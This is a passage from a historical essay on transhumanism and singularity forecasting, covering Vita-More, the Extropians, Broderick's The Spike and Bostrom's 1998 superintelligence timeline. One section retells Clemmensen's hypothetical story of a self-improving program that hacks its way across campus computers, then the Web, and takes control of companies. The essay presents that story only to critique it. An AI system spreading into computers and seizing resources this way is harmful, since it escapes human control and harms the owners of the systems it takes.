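The two posts are *Transhumanist Art Statement 2.0* (1998) and *Re: Defining Transhumanism* (1998), and the others are the *Transhumanist FAQ*, More's history and Vita-More's *CV 2023*. Nearly all of them fit with drafts in 1981 and 1982 and a finished text in 1983. But they were all written long after the event, and Vita-More revised the Statement in 1998, so they cannot show the original wording. This uncertainty affects who gets the credit, because More writes that his 1990 essay introduced "transhumanism" as the name of a philosophy, while Vita-More has described her own text as a definition of it seven years earlier. The biologist Julian Huxley had used the word in 1957, but for people who improved themselves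 while remaining human.

Vita-More's best-known text, *The Extropic Art Manifesto* (1997), is dated 1 January. In it she declared, "I am the architect of my existence", and wrote that the subjects that mattered most to transhumans were longer life, greater intelligence and creativity, and the exploration of the universe. She wanted signatures from scientists as well as artists, and her announcement, *ART: Extropic Art Manifesto* (1997), lists Walford, the pathologist whose figures on lifespan Minsky had used, among the first to sign.

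Both More and the Foresight Institute's biography of Vita-More report that the manifesto flew to Saturn on the Cassini spacecraft, which launched in October 1997. NASA did put a disc on board with more than 600,000 signatures from the public. The spacecraft burned up in Saturn's atmosphere in 2017.

### Primo Posthuman

The manifesto made the artist's own life the work of art, and Primo Posthuman was Vita-More's design for a body to suit that life. The version on Ray Kurzweil's website, *Radical body design "Primo Posthuman"* (2002), advertises "More comfort, better performance, lower price" and invites readers to imagine a body as sleek as their new automobile.

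Vita-More wanted a body built for "mobility, flexibility and longevity". Her design, Primo, would have replaceable joints, tendons and ligaments, and a new communication system along the spine. It would grow fresh skin that could change texture and colour and pass extra information to the brain. She compared Primo with the existing human body. Its genes would be replaceable instead of inherited, and its owner could change sex. It would have a hundred quadrillion synapses instead of a hundred trillion, follow several viewpoints at once and recycle its own waste.

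Vita-More dates the first design to 1996, both in *Human Body Prototype* and in her CV. But she kept changing it and gave it model years, calling it "Primo 3M+ 2001" in one place and "Primo 3M+ 2002" in another. Her present description also includes things she could hardly have written in 1996. She credits the nanotechnology of Robert Freitas, who published the first volume of his *Nanomedicine* in 1999, and writes that the body has "the architecture of AI-AGI-ASI", meaning machine intelligence from the ordinary kind through the human level to superintelligence. Hardly anyone used the term "AGI" before the 2000s. The basic idea is probably as old as she says, but the 2002 text is a safer guide to the design than her later summaries.

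In 1997 a member of the list wrote that art "shows rather than explains" and could spread Extropian ideas further than analysis alone, and Vita-More quoted the passage in *Re: Explaining Extropy to mundanes*. An essayist like More can recommend "overcoming biological limits" without naming one, but a designer has to decide what the skin is like and what happens to the digestive system. Readers can then consider whether they would want to live in the result, and may find that they object to only some parts of it. The car advertisement also moves the argument past whether such bodies should exist, since a customer looking at a new model does not ask that about cars.

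A design can hide things just as easily. Primo is a concept without the detail of an engineer's drawing, which shows how the parts fit together, so nobody could build from it or test whether a body with all those features would work. It also reflects the taste of its time. Ryan Griffis, in *Do You Have the Human V.2.0 Upgrade?*, a notice for the digital art organisation Rhizome, described it as a plan for living forever "while looking like super-models" and warned that it was not satire. Vita-More wanted people to choose their own form, but the picture she used to persuade them looked like what advertisers were already selling.

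In the 1990s Vita-More wrote much less about the singularity than Vinge or Broderick did. Her manifesto's list of vital subjects does not include machine intelligence, and in Primo it is one of the body's parts. She credits Minsky's "agents", the simple processes that make up a mind in his theory, as one of her sources. She has kept to this view as AI has changed. In a 2022 passage reproduced in Transhumanist Studies' *Human 2.0*, she groups AI with gene editing and nanomedicine as a medical technology, and concludes that people need to protect their autonomy and their right to health and long life. It is not obvious that a person would still be in charge if a superintelligence inside their body were far cleverer than the rest of them, and she does not address this problem there.

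### Waiting for the new body

Since nobody could buy a Primo, some Extropians arranged for a company to freeze them when they died. This practice, cryonics, rests on the hope that future doctors will be able to repair both the damage from freezing and whatever killed the patient. Krieger and colleagues repeated Merkle's argument that signing up can only help, because you live if it works and are dead in every other case.

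The argument ignores the price, so it would justify paying for any chance of survival, however small. It also matters whether freezing destroys the memories that make up a person. In 2015 Vita-More and Daniel Barranco published an experiment in which they trained young *C. elegans* worms to respond to a smell, froze and revived them, and found that they still responded. This is evidence that a memory can survive freezing, but a human brain cools far more slowly than a worm a millimetre long.

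More ran Alcor, an American cryonics organisation, from 2011 to 2020. Minsky sat on its scientific advisory board, which is his strongest connection to the movement.

### A magazine, a mailing list and a handshake

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel wrote in *The Extropian Creed* (2000) that Extropy's first printing was 50 copies and that it later had several thousand subscribers. Reboil's *Extropy* lists the contents of the magazine's 17 issues, published from 1988 to 1996. Early issues had articles on monogamy and psychedelic drugs, and later ones covered molecular robots and digital money. More signed his work Max T. O'Connor, his birth name, until the sixth issue, which contained the transhumanism essay and the first Principles.

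Others also took new names. Bell wrote as Tom Morrow, and The Observer (1995) mentioned people called Mark Plus and Simon! D. Levy. It also reported T-shirts, a special handshake and the greeting "Upward and Outward!" *The Subculture*, a chapter on the movement, describes a shared house called Nextropia and parties where people dressed as space colonists.

The same chapter dates the Extropy Institute to 1990, as does José Luis Cordeiro, a former director, in *The Principles of Extropy*. The magazine announced the institute's launch in its ninth issue, in summer 1992, which is better evidence for when it began work. More's chapter dates the first conference, Extro 1, to 1995 on one page and 1994 on another. The institute's *Conferences & Summits* and the 1998 Principles both give 1994. Six further conferences followed by 2005, counting online and satellite meetings.

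The group was small but attracted prominent thinkers. Moravec, Merkle, Hanson, Szabo and the economist Julian Simon all wrote for the magazine, and Drexler joined its debates. Bostrom came in through the email list, which also hosted the 1998 exchange over Vinge's singularity, and More thanked him for comments on the 1998 Principles. Goertzel named Minsky among the famous people behind the movement, but neither Minsky nor Hillis is credited with an article in any issue of the magazine after the first. Minsky was more a sympathiser than a member, and Hillis was apparently neither.

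Most historians of the movement also belonged to it. In *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0*, the sociologist James Hughes classified the Extropians as libertarians. He had a reason to stress how they differed from him, because he was campaigning for a democratic transhumanism, but More agrees that many and perhaps most transhumanists of the 1990s were broadly libertarian. Later critics have put much more emphasis on the movement's ideology.

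### Where the members went

In 1998 Bostrom and the British philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association. Bostrom (2005) explained in *A History of Transhumanist Thought* that he and Pearce wanted an organization open to transhumanists of every political view and a form of transhumanism that academics could respect. The Extropy Institute closed in 2006. The association took the name Humanity+ in 2008, and Vita-More later ran it.

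Yudkowsky wrote *The Singularitarian Principles* for people who put the singularity ahead of everything else. His Singularity Institute first tried to hasten the singularity, but soon turned to how to make a superintelligence safe. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013, and now campaigns for governments to stop anyone from building a superintelligence. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, and hired Anders Sandberg, a Swedish regular on the Extropians' list. The Oxford institute did much to make the risks of advanced AI an academic subject before the university closed it in April 2024.

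More, by contrast, proposed a "Proactionary Principle" in 2004, under which anyone who wants to restrict a technology must also count the harm the restriction would do. In 2023 he opposed a call by prominent researchers for a pause in AI development.

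## Broderick: reading the future from rising curves

Broderick also belonged to the Extropians' email list, and took several ideas for The Spike from its members. He published the book in Australia in 1997 and revised it for an American edition in 2001. Max More had asked whether people should want to change themselves, but Broderick wanted to know whether graphs of technical progress showed that everything was about to change anyway. He relied on these rising curves but distrusted them more than his title suggests, and the 1997 edition sharply describes how an earlier forecaster fooled himself with them.

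### How curves that flatten can keep rising

A technology usually improves slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it nears its limits, which makes an S on a graph. In the 2001 edition, Broderick describes Vinge's 1995 lecture in San Diego. Vinge granted that every such curve flattens, but said that progress as a whole is usually "a superposition of saturating curves". Computers, for example, had gone from relays to vacuum tubes, then to transistors and chips.

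Suppose that a new technology appears every ten years and that each can eventually perform ten times as well as the one before.

| Year | Technology A | Technology B | Technology C | Best available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | – | – | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | – | 5 |
| 10 | 9 | 10 | – | 10 |
| 15 | 10 | 50 | 10 | 50 |
| 20 | 10 | 90 | 100 | 100 |
| 25 | 10 | 100 | 500 | 500 |
| 30 | 10 | 100 | 900 | 900 |
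| 40 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Each technology levels off, yet the best one available improves about tenfold every decade for thirty years. Progress then stops at 1,000 because nobody has invented a fourth technology. Someone who looked only at the last column in year 25 would see steady growth and no sign that it would soon stop. The tenfold growth also depends on the ceilings being 10, 100 and 1,000. If they were 10, 20 and 30, the same stack would produce roughly a straight line. Stacking shows how growth can outlast any one technology, but not that the next technology will arrive.

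The growth in one of Vinge's own examples had to level off soon. He told his audience that the number of internet nodes was growing by 30 percent a month and could keep growing at that rate for a long time. At that rate, a million nodes would multiply to outnumber the people on Earth in less than three years.

Broderick asked why computing power per dollar should follow a smooth curve when the points on the graph came from separate machines. He answered only that an exponential is the next simplest curve to try after a straight line. A better reason is that chipmakers knew about Moore's law and planned their products to keep up with it, so the points were not really independent. That makes the curve a fair guide for as long as the companies can keep to their plans.

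### Where the spike comes from

People who write about the singularity often treat three kinds of growth as one. In the table, each kind starts at 1 and first doubles after ten years.

| Kind of growth | Years for each doubling | After 20 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 10, 10, 10, 10 … | 4 | 1,024 |
| Faster than exponential | 10, 5, 3.3, 2.5 … | More than 8 | A number with about 3,700 digits |
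| True singularity | 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25 … | Infinite | No value |

The last row follows the formula 20/(20 − t), where t is the number of years since the start. It reaches 2 in year 10 and 4 in year 15, and at year 20 the formula divides by zero. The middle row soon becomes enormous but stays finite at every date, because the sum of its doubling times grows without limit.

An exponential curve has no spike, because the point where it seems to shoot upwards depends on where the graph ends. On an ordinary scale, a graph ending in 1950 seems to shoot upwards just before 1950, and extending it to 2050 moves the bend to just before 2050. Broderick noted that the curve becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale. A stack of technologies like the one above, even if it went on forever, would therefore not produce the event he named his book after. That would need growth faster than exponential,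 and the reason for expecting it is Good's and Vinge's argument that smarter designers would build still smarter ones. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, treated the two ideas separately and used the stacked curves to explain only the progress of hardware.

### Stine's infinite speeds

G. Harry Stine, an American rocket engineer and science fiction writer, had published "Science Fiction Is Too Conservative" in Analog in May 1961. He extended several trends into the future and accepted the results. In *STINE*, Broderick (1997) posted the passage about him from the first edition of The Spike to the email list. Stine's graph of transport speeds showed crewed vehicles reaching "near-infinite speeds by 1982". He thought the energy for this would be no problem, because another curve showed that by 1981 a single person would control as much energy as the sun produces.

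Sullivan (1996) had already quoted more of the article to the list in *PREDICTION*. Stine's curves also implied that anyone born after 2000 would live for ever, barring accidents, and that the Earth would run out of room for people early in the twenty-first century.

Broderick called the curves "totally bogus" because each joined four or five quite different histories. He pointed out that athletes keep breaking records, but nobody will run a mile in a tenth of a second. But a curve made by joining different histories is also what Vinge meant by a superposition. Stine's speed curve ran through a series of faster and faster vehicles, ending with the rocket, and it failed because nothing replaced the rocket. The crew of Apollo 10 set a speed record in 1969 that stood for more than fifty years. In the list's discussion of The Spike, Finney remarked that someone extending such a curve from about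 1970 would have predicted people at Jupiter by 2000.

Stine did best with computers. He guessed that the brain had four billion circuits and that a computer, or many small ones linked together, might have as many by 1970. The Cray-2 supercomputer of 1985 could hold about 16 billion bits in its memory, each with its own tiny circuit, so this forecast was about fifteen years too early, while his speed forecast was simply wrong. Computers could still improve a great deal before reaching any physical limit, while rockets could improve only a little. This difference is the best defence of Broderick's method, but it comes from physics and engineering, and nobody could have learned it from the curves alone.

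In December 1996 Broderick told the list that Stine's future might still arrive, perhaps 50 or 100 years late. He had asked Stine about the old forecasts, and Stine had replied only that science fiction was still too conservative.

### What prime numbers measure

Broderick's most original evidence is the growth of the largest known prime number. A prime has no divisors except one and itself. The record rose from 79 digits in 1951 to 378,632 in 1996 and more than two million in 1999. Broderick concluded that Moore's law was holding up well and that the trend was even speeding up. This passage comes from the 2001 edition, since it covers a discovery made in June 1999.

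He illustrated the last leap by calculating that the number had in effect doubled every eleven seconds between January 1998 and June 1999. His arithmetic is right, because both records have the form 2^p − 1, so each increase of one in p doubles the number, and p rose by nearly four million in about 42 million seconds. But a number's size doesn't measure computing power, and no computer was doubling in power every eleven seconds. Anyone can write down 10^3,000,000 in a moment, but it is hard to find a number that large and prove it prime.

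For numbers of this form, the standard method is the Lucas–Lehmer test:

1. Start with 4.
2. Square it, subtract 2, and keep the remainder after dividing by 2^p − 1.
3. Do the same to the result, until you have done it p − 2 times in all.
4. If you end with zero, the number is prime.

For p = 5 the number is 31, and the steps give 4, 14, 8 and 0, so 31 is prime. A number with twice as many digits needs twice as many squarings, and with the best methods each squaring takes slightly more than twice as long, so one test takes a little over four times as long. Primes of this kind also become rarer, so a searcher has to test about twice as many candidates, and the whole search takes roughly eight times as much computation. These two rules give a range for how quickly the work behind the records grew. The digit counts come from Caldwell's *The Largest Known Prime by Year*.

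| Period | Digits in the record | Time for the work to double |
|---|---|---|
| 1951–1996 | 79 to 378,632 | 15 to 22 months |
| 1996–1999 | 378,632 to 2,098,960 | 4 to 7 months |
| 1999–2024 | 2,098,960 to 41,024,320 | 24 to 36 months |

The first row shows that Broderick's conclusion was better than his argument for it. Over 45 years, the work of finding record primes grew at about the rate people expected of Moore's law. Some of that growth came from cleverer methods, though, and Caldwell thinks that in the long run the mathematics always determines how large a prime people can find.

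The speeding up had another cause. Record hunters mostly used supercomputers until 1996, when the Great Internet Mersenne Prime Search (GIMPS) began to share the work among volunteers. *GIMPS Finds a Prime!* describes the project's first success, in November 1996, when it had more than 700 volunteers. By the time of a later record, Stone (2004), in *Largest Known Prime Number Finally Found*, counted over 60,000 people and 200,000 computers. The number of people lending their machines grew very fast in the late 1990s, and Moore's law doesn't cover that growth, since it describes how much computing power a given sum buys. Once the project was large, the pace fell below that of the supercomputer years. Caldwell used to predict when the next milestones would come, but he stopped because his last prediction was so far off.

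Broderick made one forecast that anyone could check. Using a method devised by Greg Jones, an aerospace engineer, he put the chance of a three-million-digit prime by November 2001 at nearly 80 percent. Weisstein (2001), in *New Mersenne Prime Announced*, reported that news of a new prime reached the project's mailing list on 14 November 2001, and that the number itself followed on 5 December. It has 4,053,946 digits. Broderick was right if "by November" includes November itself, and otherwise missed by two weeks. The forecast was impressive either way, but one success at 80 percent is weak evidence for a method. Much the same method would have been badly wrong over the next twenty years.

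### The bogosity scale

Broderick knew that readers would suspect him of wishful thinking, so in the 2001 edition he offered a "bogosity" scale. It runs from one to ten and measures how much wishful thinking, nonsense and trickery a claim contains.

| Claim | Broderick's score |
|---|---|
| Flat Earth, creation science | 10 |
| Cold fusion | 8.9 or 9 |
| Parapsychology | 5 (many scientists would say 8 or 9) |
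| Nanotechnology in the near future | 5 (many scientists would go only a little lower than for parapsychology) |
| The rising curve of science towards a singularity | 5, "for the moment" |
| Evolution, relativity, quantum theory | 0, for this year |

The scale seems partly a joke, since it starts at one but includes scores of zero. Broderick's serious point is that scores should change as people learn more. But he did not say how to calculate a score, and a 5 meant only that he was undecided. He gave the singularity the same score as the paranormal, but he wrote several books on the paranormal and was unusually generous to it, so the matching score is less damning to the singularity than it looks.

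For a more sober comparison, Broderick turned to the US Air Force's study of the world in 2025, released in June 1996. More than 200 people worked on it for a year and produced 3,300 pages built around six scenarios. In one, multinational companies run the world. In another, China dominates while America sinks into gloom. In a third, 15 percent of humanity is rich and the rest are angry. The most futuristic, Digital Cacophony, combines explosive growth with artificial organs, virtual reality and a great deal of anxiety. Broderick complained that not even this one included technology that breaks with the past.

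The planners correctly expected 2025 to still be a recognisable world of states, armies and companies. But they had left something out, as Broderick said. By 2025 hundreds of millions of people were talking to machines that could write and reason, and none of the six futures he summarised depends on such machines. Respectable forecasters can also be too bold. In the 1997 edition, Broderick quoted a British Telecommunications team that expected the average Western lifespan to reach 100 years by 2020. He called the team's projections modest, but the actual figure was about 80.

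### The student and the internet

For the opposite extreme, Broderick turned to Dan Clemmensen, another member of the email list. In *Paths to the Singularity*, Clemmensen (1996) defined intelligence as technical creativity and expected the first superhuman intelligence to be a person and a computer working together. The person would set goals, recognise patterns and make decisions, while the computer stored, calculated and drew pictures of the data. He thought a screen, a joystick and a microphone would be enough hardware. Only the software was missing, and the plan needed no breakthrough in understanding the mind.

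Broderick quoted the story version in the 2001 edition. A student at MIT connects a decision-support program to a store of knowledge about software and a graphical display. At two in the morning he asks it to improve itself. It works, so he uses the better version on the operating system and then on his hacking program. He takes over the computers in his dormitory, then those on campus, and by six the whole Web. By the end of the trading day he controls a collection of companies. In the paper, the new intelligence would use such companies to build its own machine tools within three weeks.

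Hanson objected in October 1996 that people had used computers to improve computers for half a century, and growth had stayed fairly steady. Clemmensen answered that the internet had not yet reached a critical mass, and that one more piece of software might set off a sudden change, as a seed crystal does in very cold water. Hanson replied that machines had been joining the internet for years and that software of that type already existed. He said Clemmensen had to be imagining some special number of machines and some special property of programs that nobody had seen, and he called both "wishful thinking".

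Hanson had the stronger argument, because Clemmensen gave no way to tell how far off the threshold was and could have explained any number of quiet years in the same way. The quiet years did not prove Clemmensen wrong, though, since a threshold can exist without any sign of it beforehand. The weakest step in the story is the repeated improvement. A program that speeds up software can speed itself up, but it will find less to improve on a second pass and almost nothing on a third. To keep improving, it would need new ideas, which would have to come from the student. The program's spread was more believable, since in 1988 a graduate student's program had got into thousands of computers within a day.

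Broderick observed that the result looked more like an ordinary person with a powerful tool than a superintelligence. Two years after his paper, Clemmensen conceded that his choice of an instant change was easy to attack on reasonable grounds. He still thought AI without a human partner had almost no chance of starting the singularity, although AI later made the faster progress.

Clemmensen expected all this by May 2006, but came to think that it would be illogical for anyone to agree with him. He reasoned that if technology advances exponentially or faster, most of the change needed for a singularity will come in the last year before it, so nobody can see it coming ten years ahead. Broderick found this argument persuasive, though he called the date preposterous. The argument holds only if progress doubles more than once a year. With a doubling time of 18 months, about 37 percent of the total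 change comes in the final year, and an observer ten years earlier would have a long, regular curve to extrapolate from.

### How people received the book

Yudkowsky (1997), in *Review of "The Spike"*, called the first edition "Wrong, but interesting and informative", which he thought was the most anyone could hope for in a book about the future. He appeared in the book himself, and was 17 when he reviewed it. Broderick expressed horror at his suggestion of altering children's brains, but Yudkowsky thought he was only pretending to be shocked. He complained that the book gave his dramatic conclusions without his reasoning, and that a few sentences taken out of context made him look like a socialist. His most serious complaint was that Broderick spent so much of the book picturing life after the singularity in human terms. He thought people should leave that to their future selves and work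 out how to reach the singularity.

Reviewers of the American edition had less of a stake in the subject. Publishers Weekly, in *THE SPIKE*, found the book enthusiastic and thought it might bring the debate to a wider public, though its vocabulary might be too technical for the average reader. Spinrad (2001), a science fiction novelist reviewing for the magazine Asimov's, was harsher in *Norman Spinrad on THE SPIKE*. He found the book sometimes fascinating and sometimes boring, and complained that Broderick seemed to forget he was writing a kind of science fiction. He also wrongly credited Vinge with coining "the Spike", which was Broderick's term.

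In the Journal of Consciousness Studies, Broderick (2012) called his book the first book-length consideration of the technological singularity. The SF Encyclopedia partly supports him by listing it as one of two nonfiction books on the theme, the other from 2007, but the list omits even Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*. Moravec had published a book about machines that surpass people in 1988, so Broderick's claim is fair only if it is limited to books about the singularity under that name. With that limit, it appears to be correct.

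In 2005 Broderick told Locus, the science fiction trade magazine, that the technologies he had described in The Spike might make many of the world's problems go away, and that the urgent question was whether people could get through the decades before they arrived. In the 2012 article he returned to the S-curves, with each new curve taking over as the last one flattens, and to Stine, whose article he now cited as an early source of the idea of accelerating change. This time he presented the curves as a "what if". If they did lead to a singularity, he wrote, there would be no pattern left to base reasonable expectations on, "Merely — opacity". He died in Portugal in April 2025, at the age of 80.

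## Estimating the date from the brain and the computer

Predicting a date from a rising curve requires knowing how high the curve must rise. Broderick never specified that height, but in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) tried to. He estimated how many operations a human brain performs per second, calculated how many doublings computers would need to match it, and then asked where the software would come from. He set out a case for expecting superhuman artificial intelligence "within the first third of the next century", or by about 2033.

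Bostrom did not count companies or the scientific community as superintelligences. They can do things that no individual can, but in many fields they do worse than a single person. For example, he pointed out that you cannot have a real-time conversation with the scientific community. Hillis later did count corporations and nation states, which would mean that superintelligence already exists and its arrival hardly needs predicting.

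### Two estimates of the brain's speed

Bostrom's upper estimate multiplies four round numbers. A brain has about 100 billion nerve cells, each cell has about 5,000 synapses, each synapse carries about 100 signals a second, and he allowed 5 bits for each signal:

10^11 × 5,000 × 100 × 5 = 2.5 × 10^17

He rounded this to 10^17 operations a second. He thought the true figure could not be much higher but might be much lower, because large groups of cells often have to fire together before a signal stands out from the noise. The firing rate is his most doubtful number. Neuroscientists now think the average cell in the cortex fires about once a second or less, which by itself would make the estimate a hundred times smaller.

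The lower estimate comes from Moravec, who had spent decades programming robots to see. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started with the retina, a piece of nervous tissue whose job engineers already knew how to do:

1. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina. Each reports on edges or movement in one small patch of the image, about ten times a second, which makes ten million detections a second.
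2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for one such detection, so it would need a billion instructions a second to match the retina.
3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina.
4. A computer would therefore need about 100 trillion (10^14) instructions a second to match the brain.

This allows only 1,000 instructions a second for each nerve cell. Moravec admitted that this was probably too few to simulate a real cell, which can produce 1,000 finely timed pulses a second. He was estimating what an efficient program would need to do the same job as a group of a thousand cells, while Bostrom's upper figure is for simulating every cell separately. This difference accounts for much of the thousandfold gap between the two estimates.

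The scaling from retina to brain is the weak step. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, explained that he first scaled by the number of cells and got 10^13, then switched to volume because brain cells tend to be much larger than retinal ones, and got 10^14. He may also have underestimated the retina's volume. He described the retina as less than a centimetre square, but anatomists put its area at about 11 square centimetres. At the thickness he gave, half a millimetre, the brain is then less than 3,000 times as large as the retina. This lowers the estimate to about 3 × 10^12, and the fastest computer of 1997 already had half that speed. Leaving out the layer of light-sensing cells would raise the estimate somewhat.

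Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. He rated Deep Blue's specialized chips as equal to a general-purpose computer running at 3 × 10^12 instructions a second, a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. Kasparov had played the machine almost level, which implied that he used about a thirtieth of his brain's power on chess, a fraction Moravec found plausible. But the amount of computing that chess requires depends heavily on the program. In 2009 Pocket Fritz 4, running on a mobile phone, won a tournament in Buenos Aires at grandmaster level while examining about 20,000 positions a second, compared with about 200 million for Deep Blue.

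Other estimates fall between these two. Kurzweil used 2 × 10^16 in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. In 2020 Joseph Carlsmith reviewed the question for the foundation Open Philanthropy and thought it more likely than not that 10^15 would be enough, though he was far from sure.

### Counting the doublings

Bostrom began with the fastest supercomputer of December 1997, which performed 1.5 × 10^12 operations a second. He took Moore's law to mean that computing speed doubles every 18 months, but noted that the latest figures suggested 12 months, so he calculated with both rates.

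| Speed to reach | Doublings needed | At 12 months each | At 18 months each | Bostrom's dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | 6.1 | 2004 | 2007 | 2004 and 2008 |
| 10^17 | 16.0 | 2014 | 2022 | (none) |
| 2.5 × 10^17 | 17.3 | 2015 | 2024 | 2015 and 2024 |

His dates for the upper estimate match the unrounded product, 2.5 × 10^17, although the target stated in the paper is 10^17. His date of 2008 is one year later than the calculated date.

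Errors in estimating the brain's computing power have little effect on the dates. A tenfold error changes the answer by only 3.3 doublings, or three to five years, so two estimates that differ by a factor of a thousand produce dates only 10 to 16 years apart. The method depends much more on the doublings continuing. Bostrom doubted that Moore's law could predict much beyond about 2012, and his upper dates fall later than that. After 2012, he wrote, one would have to look at what was physically possible, which is not enough to predict when people will build it.

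Spending more money could not make up for missing doublings in computer speed. The US government had ordered a machine only twice as fast as the record holder, for 94 million dollars. Bostrom also expected researchers in artificial intelligence to wait up to ten years longer than weapons designers for computers of a given speed. Adding ten years to 2024 gives 2034, which is probably how he arrived at the first third of the century, though he didn't show the calculation.

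Bostrom used the same hardware argument to explain why AI had disappointed people in the 1970s and 1980s. Following Moravec, he noted that computers had become cheaper in those decades but research budgets had shrunk just as fast. In the mid-1960s a laboratory might have had a ten-million-dollar machine, and by the 1990s much of the work ran on personal computers. For most of that time researchers had about a million instructions a second, which Moravec compared to an insect's brain. On this account, no one could have succeeded with those machines, so the failures are no evidence about later attempts. That is a fair answer to an objection, but it doesn't show that better hardware would be enough.

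### Copying how a brain learns

Bostrom did not try to extrapolate progress in software from a graph, which nobody could do. He had little faith in projects such as CYC, for which a team had spent more than a decade typing in facts and rules of thumb. He wanted a machine that learned as a child does. Besides fast hardware, it would need sights and sounds to learn from, the right learning rules and a suitable initial structure.

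Cameras, microphones and robot limbs could supply the experience. He guessed that the brain uses very few learning rules, perhaps only two or three. He worried more about the initial structure, because if evolution had given each mental ability its own intricate inborn circuit, engineers might have to copy all of them.

Bostrom, however, thought the evidence suggested that the cortex depends more on learning than on detailed inborn knowledge. When experimenters redirected the visual nerves of newborn ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing, that part became sensitive to visual features. People who have been blind from an early age use their visual cortex to read Braille. Young children often recover from large injuries to the cortex because other areas take over the work. The cortex also looks much the same across regions and species, and humans evolved from their ape-like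 ancestors too quickly for evolution to have built much detailed knowledge into it. Bostrom conceded that whales have larger cortices than people but no comparable language. He suggested that a small difference might account for that, such as an inborn drive to learn about abstract relationships.

This is good evidence that one general method can learn many things, but it doesn't show how soon anyone would discover the method. Bostrom gave neuroscientists about 15 years, until 2012, and called this "a wild guess". He defended it by pointing out that computational neuroscience had hardly existed in 1982. But a young field can grow fast and still be far from its goal.

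His plan also omits the time it would take to educate the machine. Bostrom (2000), in *When Machines Outsmart Humans*, compared the new system to a toddler that people would have to teach. A computer that only just matched the brain's speed would presumably learn at a child's pace. If the hardware reached AI laboratories in 2034, the first machine would finish its education in the 2050s, unless computers got much faster in the meantime or someone found a quicker way to teach them.

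Bostrom also had to choose a learning rule. Backpropagation is the standard way to calculate how gradient descent should adjust a network's connections. He thought it worked well for networks of up to a few thousand cells but became far too slow for large ones. It also needed someone to supply the correct answer for every output. Hebbian learning, which strengthens a connection when the cells at both ends are active together, doesn't need correct answers. In the first version of the paper, Bostrom (1997) called Hebbian learning "perfectly scaleable". Ten months later he wrote only that it might scale better than backpropagation.

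### Second thoughts, 1998 to 2008

Bostrom added four postscripts to the paper. In October 1998 he reported that IBM would deliver a machine running at 10^13 operations a second in 2000, slightly ahead of the trend. In August 2000 he wrote that IBM was working on a machine a hundred times faster, due in about 2005. He now thought the best measure of progress was how much computing power a fixed sum, say 100 million dollars, would buy, since manufacturers were gaining speed by adding processors instead of making each one faster.

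By October 2005 the fastest computer had reached 2.6 × 10^14 operations a second, passing Moravec's estimate, but Bostrom saw no dramatic breakthrough in general AI. He also reported on Blue Brain, a Swiss project to simulate a small column of cortex in great chemical and electrical detail, and calculated that simulating a whole brain at that level would need about 2 × 10^19 operations a second. With his own figure of 100 billion nerve cells, the total is ten times higher. Either way, a realistic simulation was much further off than 2024. In 2015 the Blue Brain team published a simulation of about 31,000 rat brain cells.

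The last postscript, from March 2008, made the biggest change. Bostrom explained that he had chosen the word "case" deliberately, and that one could also make a case against. All things considered, he gave superintelligence by 2033 less than an even chance. It was understandable to read the abstract as a forecast, but he had not attached a probability to it before.

### The hardware came on time

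Bostrom's hardware dates held up very well. The Top500 list ranks supercomputers by how many calculations they complete each second on a standard problem.

| Speed | Bostrom's range | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | 2004 to 2008 | Blue Gene/L passed it in 2005 |
| 10^17 | (none) | Summit passed it in June 2018 |
| 2.5 × 10^17 | 2015 to 2024 | Fugaku passed it in June 2020 |

He was also right to doubt the years after 2012. The record doubled about every 13 months from the end of 1997 to June 2013, and has doubled about every two years since. Governments also paid more for the machines, with Fugaku's programme costing around a billion dollars, so computing per dollar, Bostrom's revised measure, grew more slowly than the records did.

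Bostrom's estimate in his 2000 article was even closer, but partly by luck. Assuming that speeds would double every two years, he expected computers to reach 10^17 before 2019, and Summit did so in mid-2018. He apparently started from IBM's promise of 10^15 in 2005. No computer reached that speed until 2008, but speeds then doubled faster than he had assumed, which made up for the delay.

He and Moravec were wrong about who would have the machines. Moravec asked why anyone would tie up a twenty-million-dollar computer to make one imitation human "when millions of inexpensive original-model humans are available". He thought human-like machines would make economic sense only when their brains cost about $1,000, which he expected in the 2020s. But in 2020 Microsoft built OpenAI one of the world's fastest computers, with 10,000 graphics chips, and AI companies have since outspent governments.

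The $1,000 threshold mattered much less than Moravec thought, because AI companies today serve millions of users with one costly training run. He had described a similar arrangement himself when he wrote that robots could share what they learned, so a large computer at the factory would do the training and the makers would copy the results into many cheaper machines.

By 2020, a graphics card costing less than $1,000 could do over 10^14 simple, low-precision operations a second. It had about ten thousand megabytes of memory, far less than the 100 million megabytes Moravec estimated a brain needs. He based the estimate on his observation that computers had always had about one byte of memory for each instruction per second. Kurzweil had expected $1,000 to buy his higher figure, 2 × 10^16 operations a second, by about 2020, which was too high by a factor of about a hundred.

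### The software came by another road

Bostrom was right to favor learning over projects like CYC. But engineers trained the AI of the 2020s with backpropagation, which he had expected to fail on large networks. The leading image-recognition network of 2012 had 650,000 artificial neurons. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion adjustable connection strengths. Graphics chips made the calculations fast enough, and large datasets gave the networks enough to learn from.

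Text also solved the problem of supplying correct answers. A language model learns by predicting the next word in a passage, and nobody has to provide the answer because the passage already contains it. Neuroscience provided some early inspiration, including the layered design of vision networks, but engineers went ahead without knowing the brain's learning rules. The breakthrough in image recognition came in the year Bostrom had guessed for the software, but it came from different research than he had expected.

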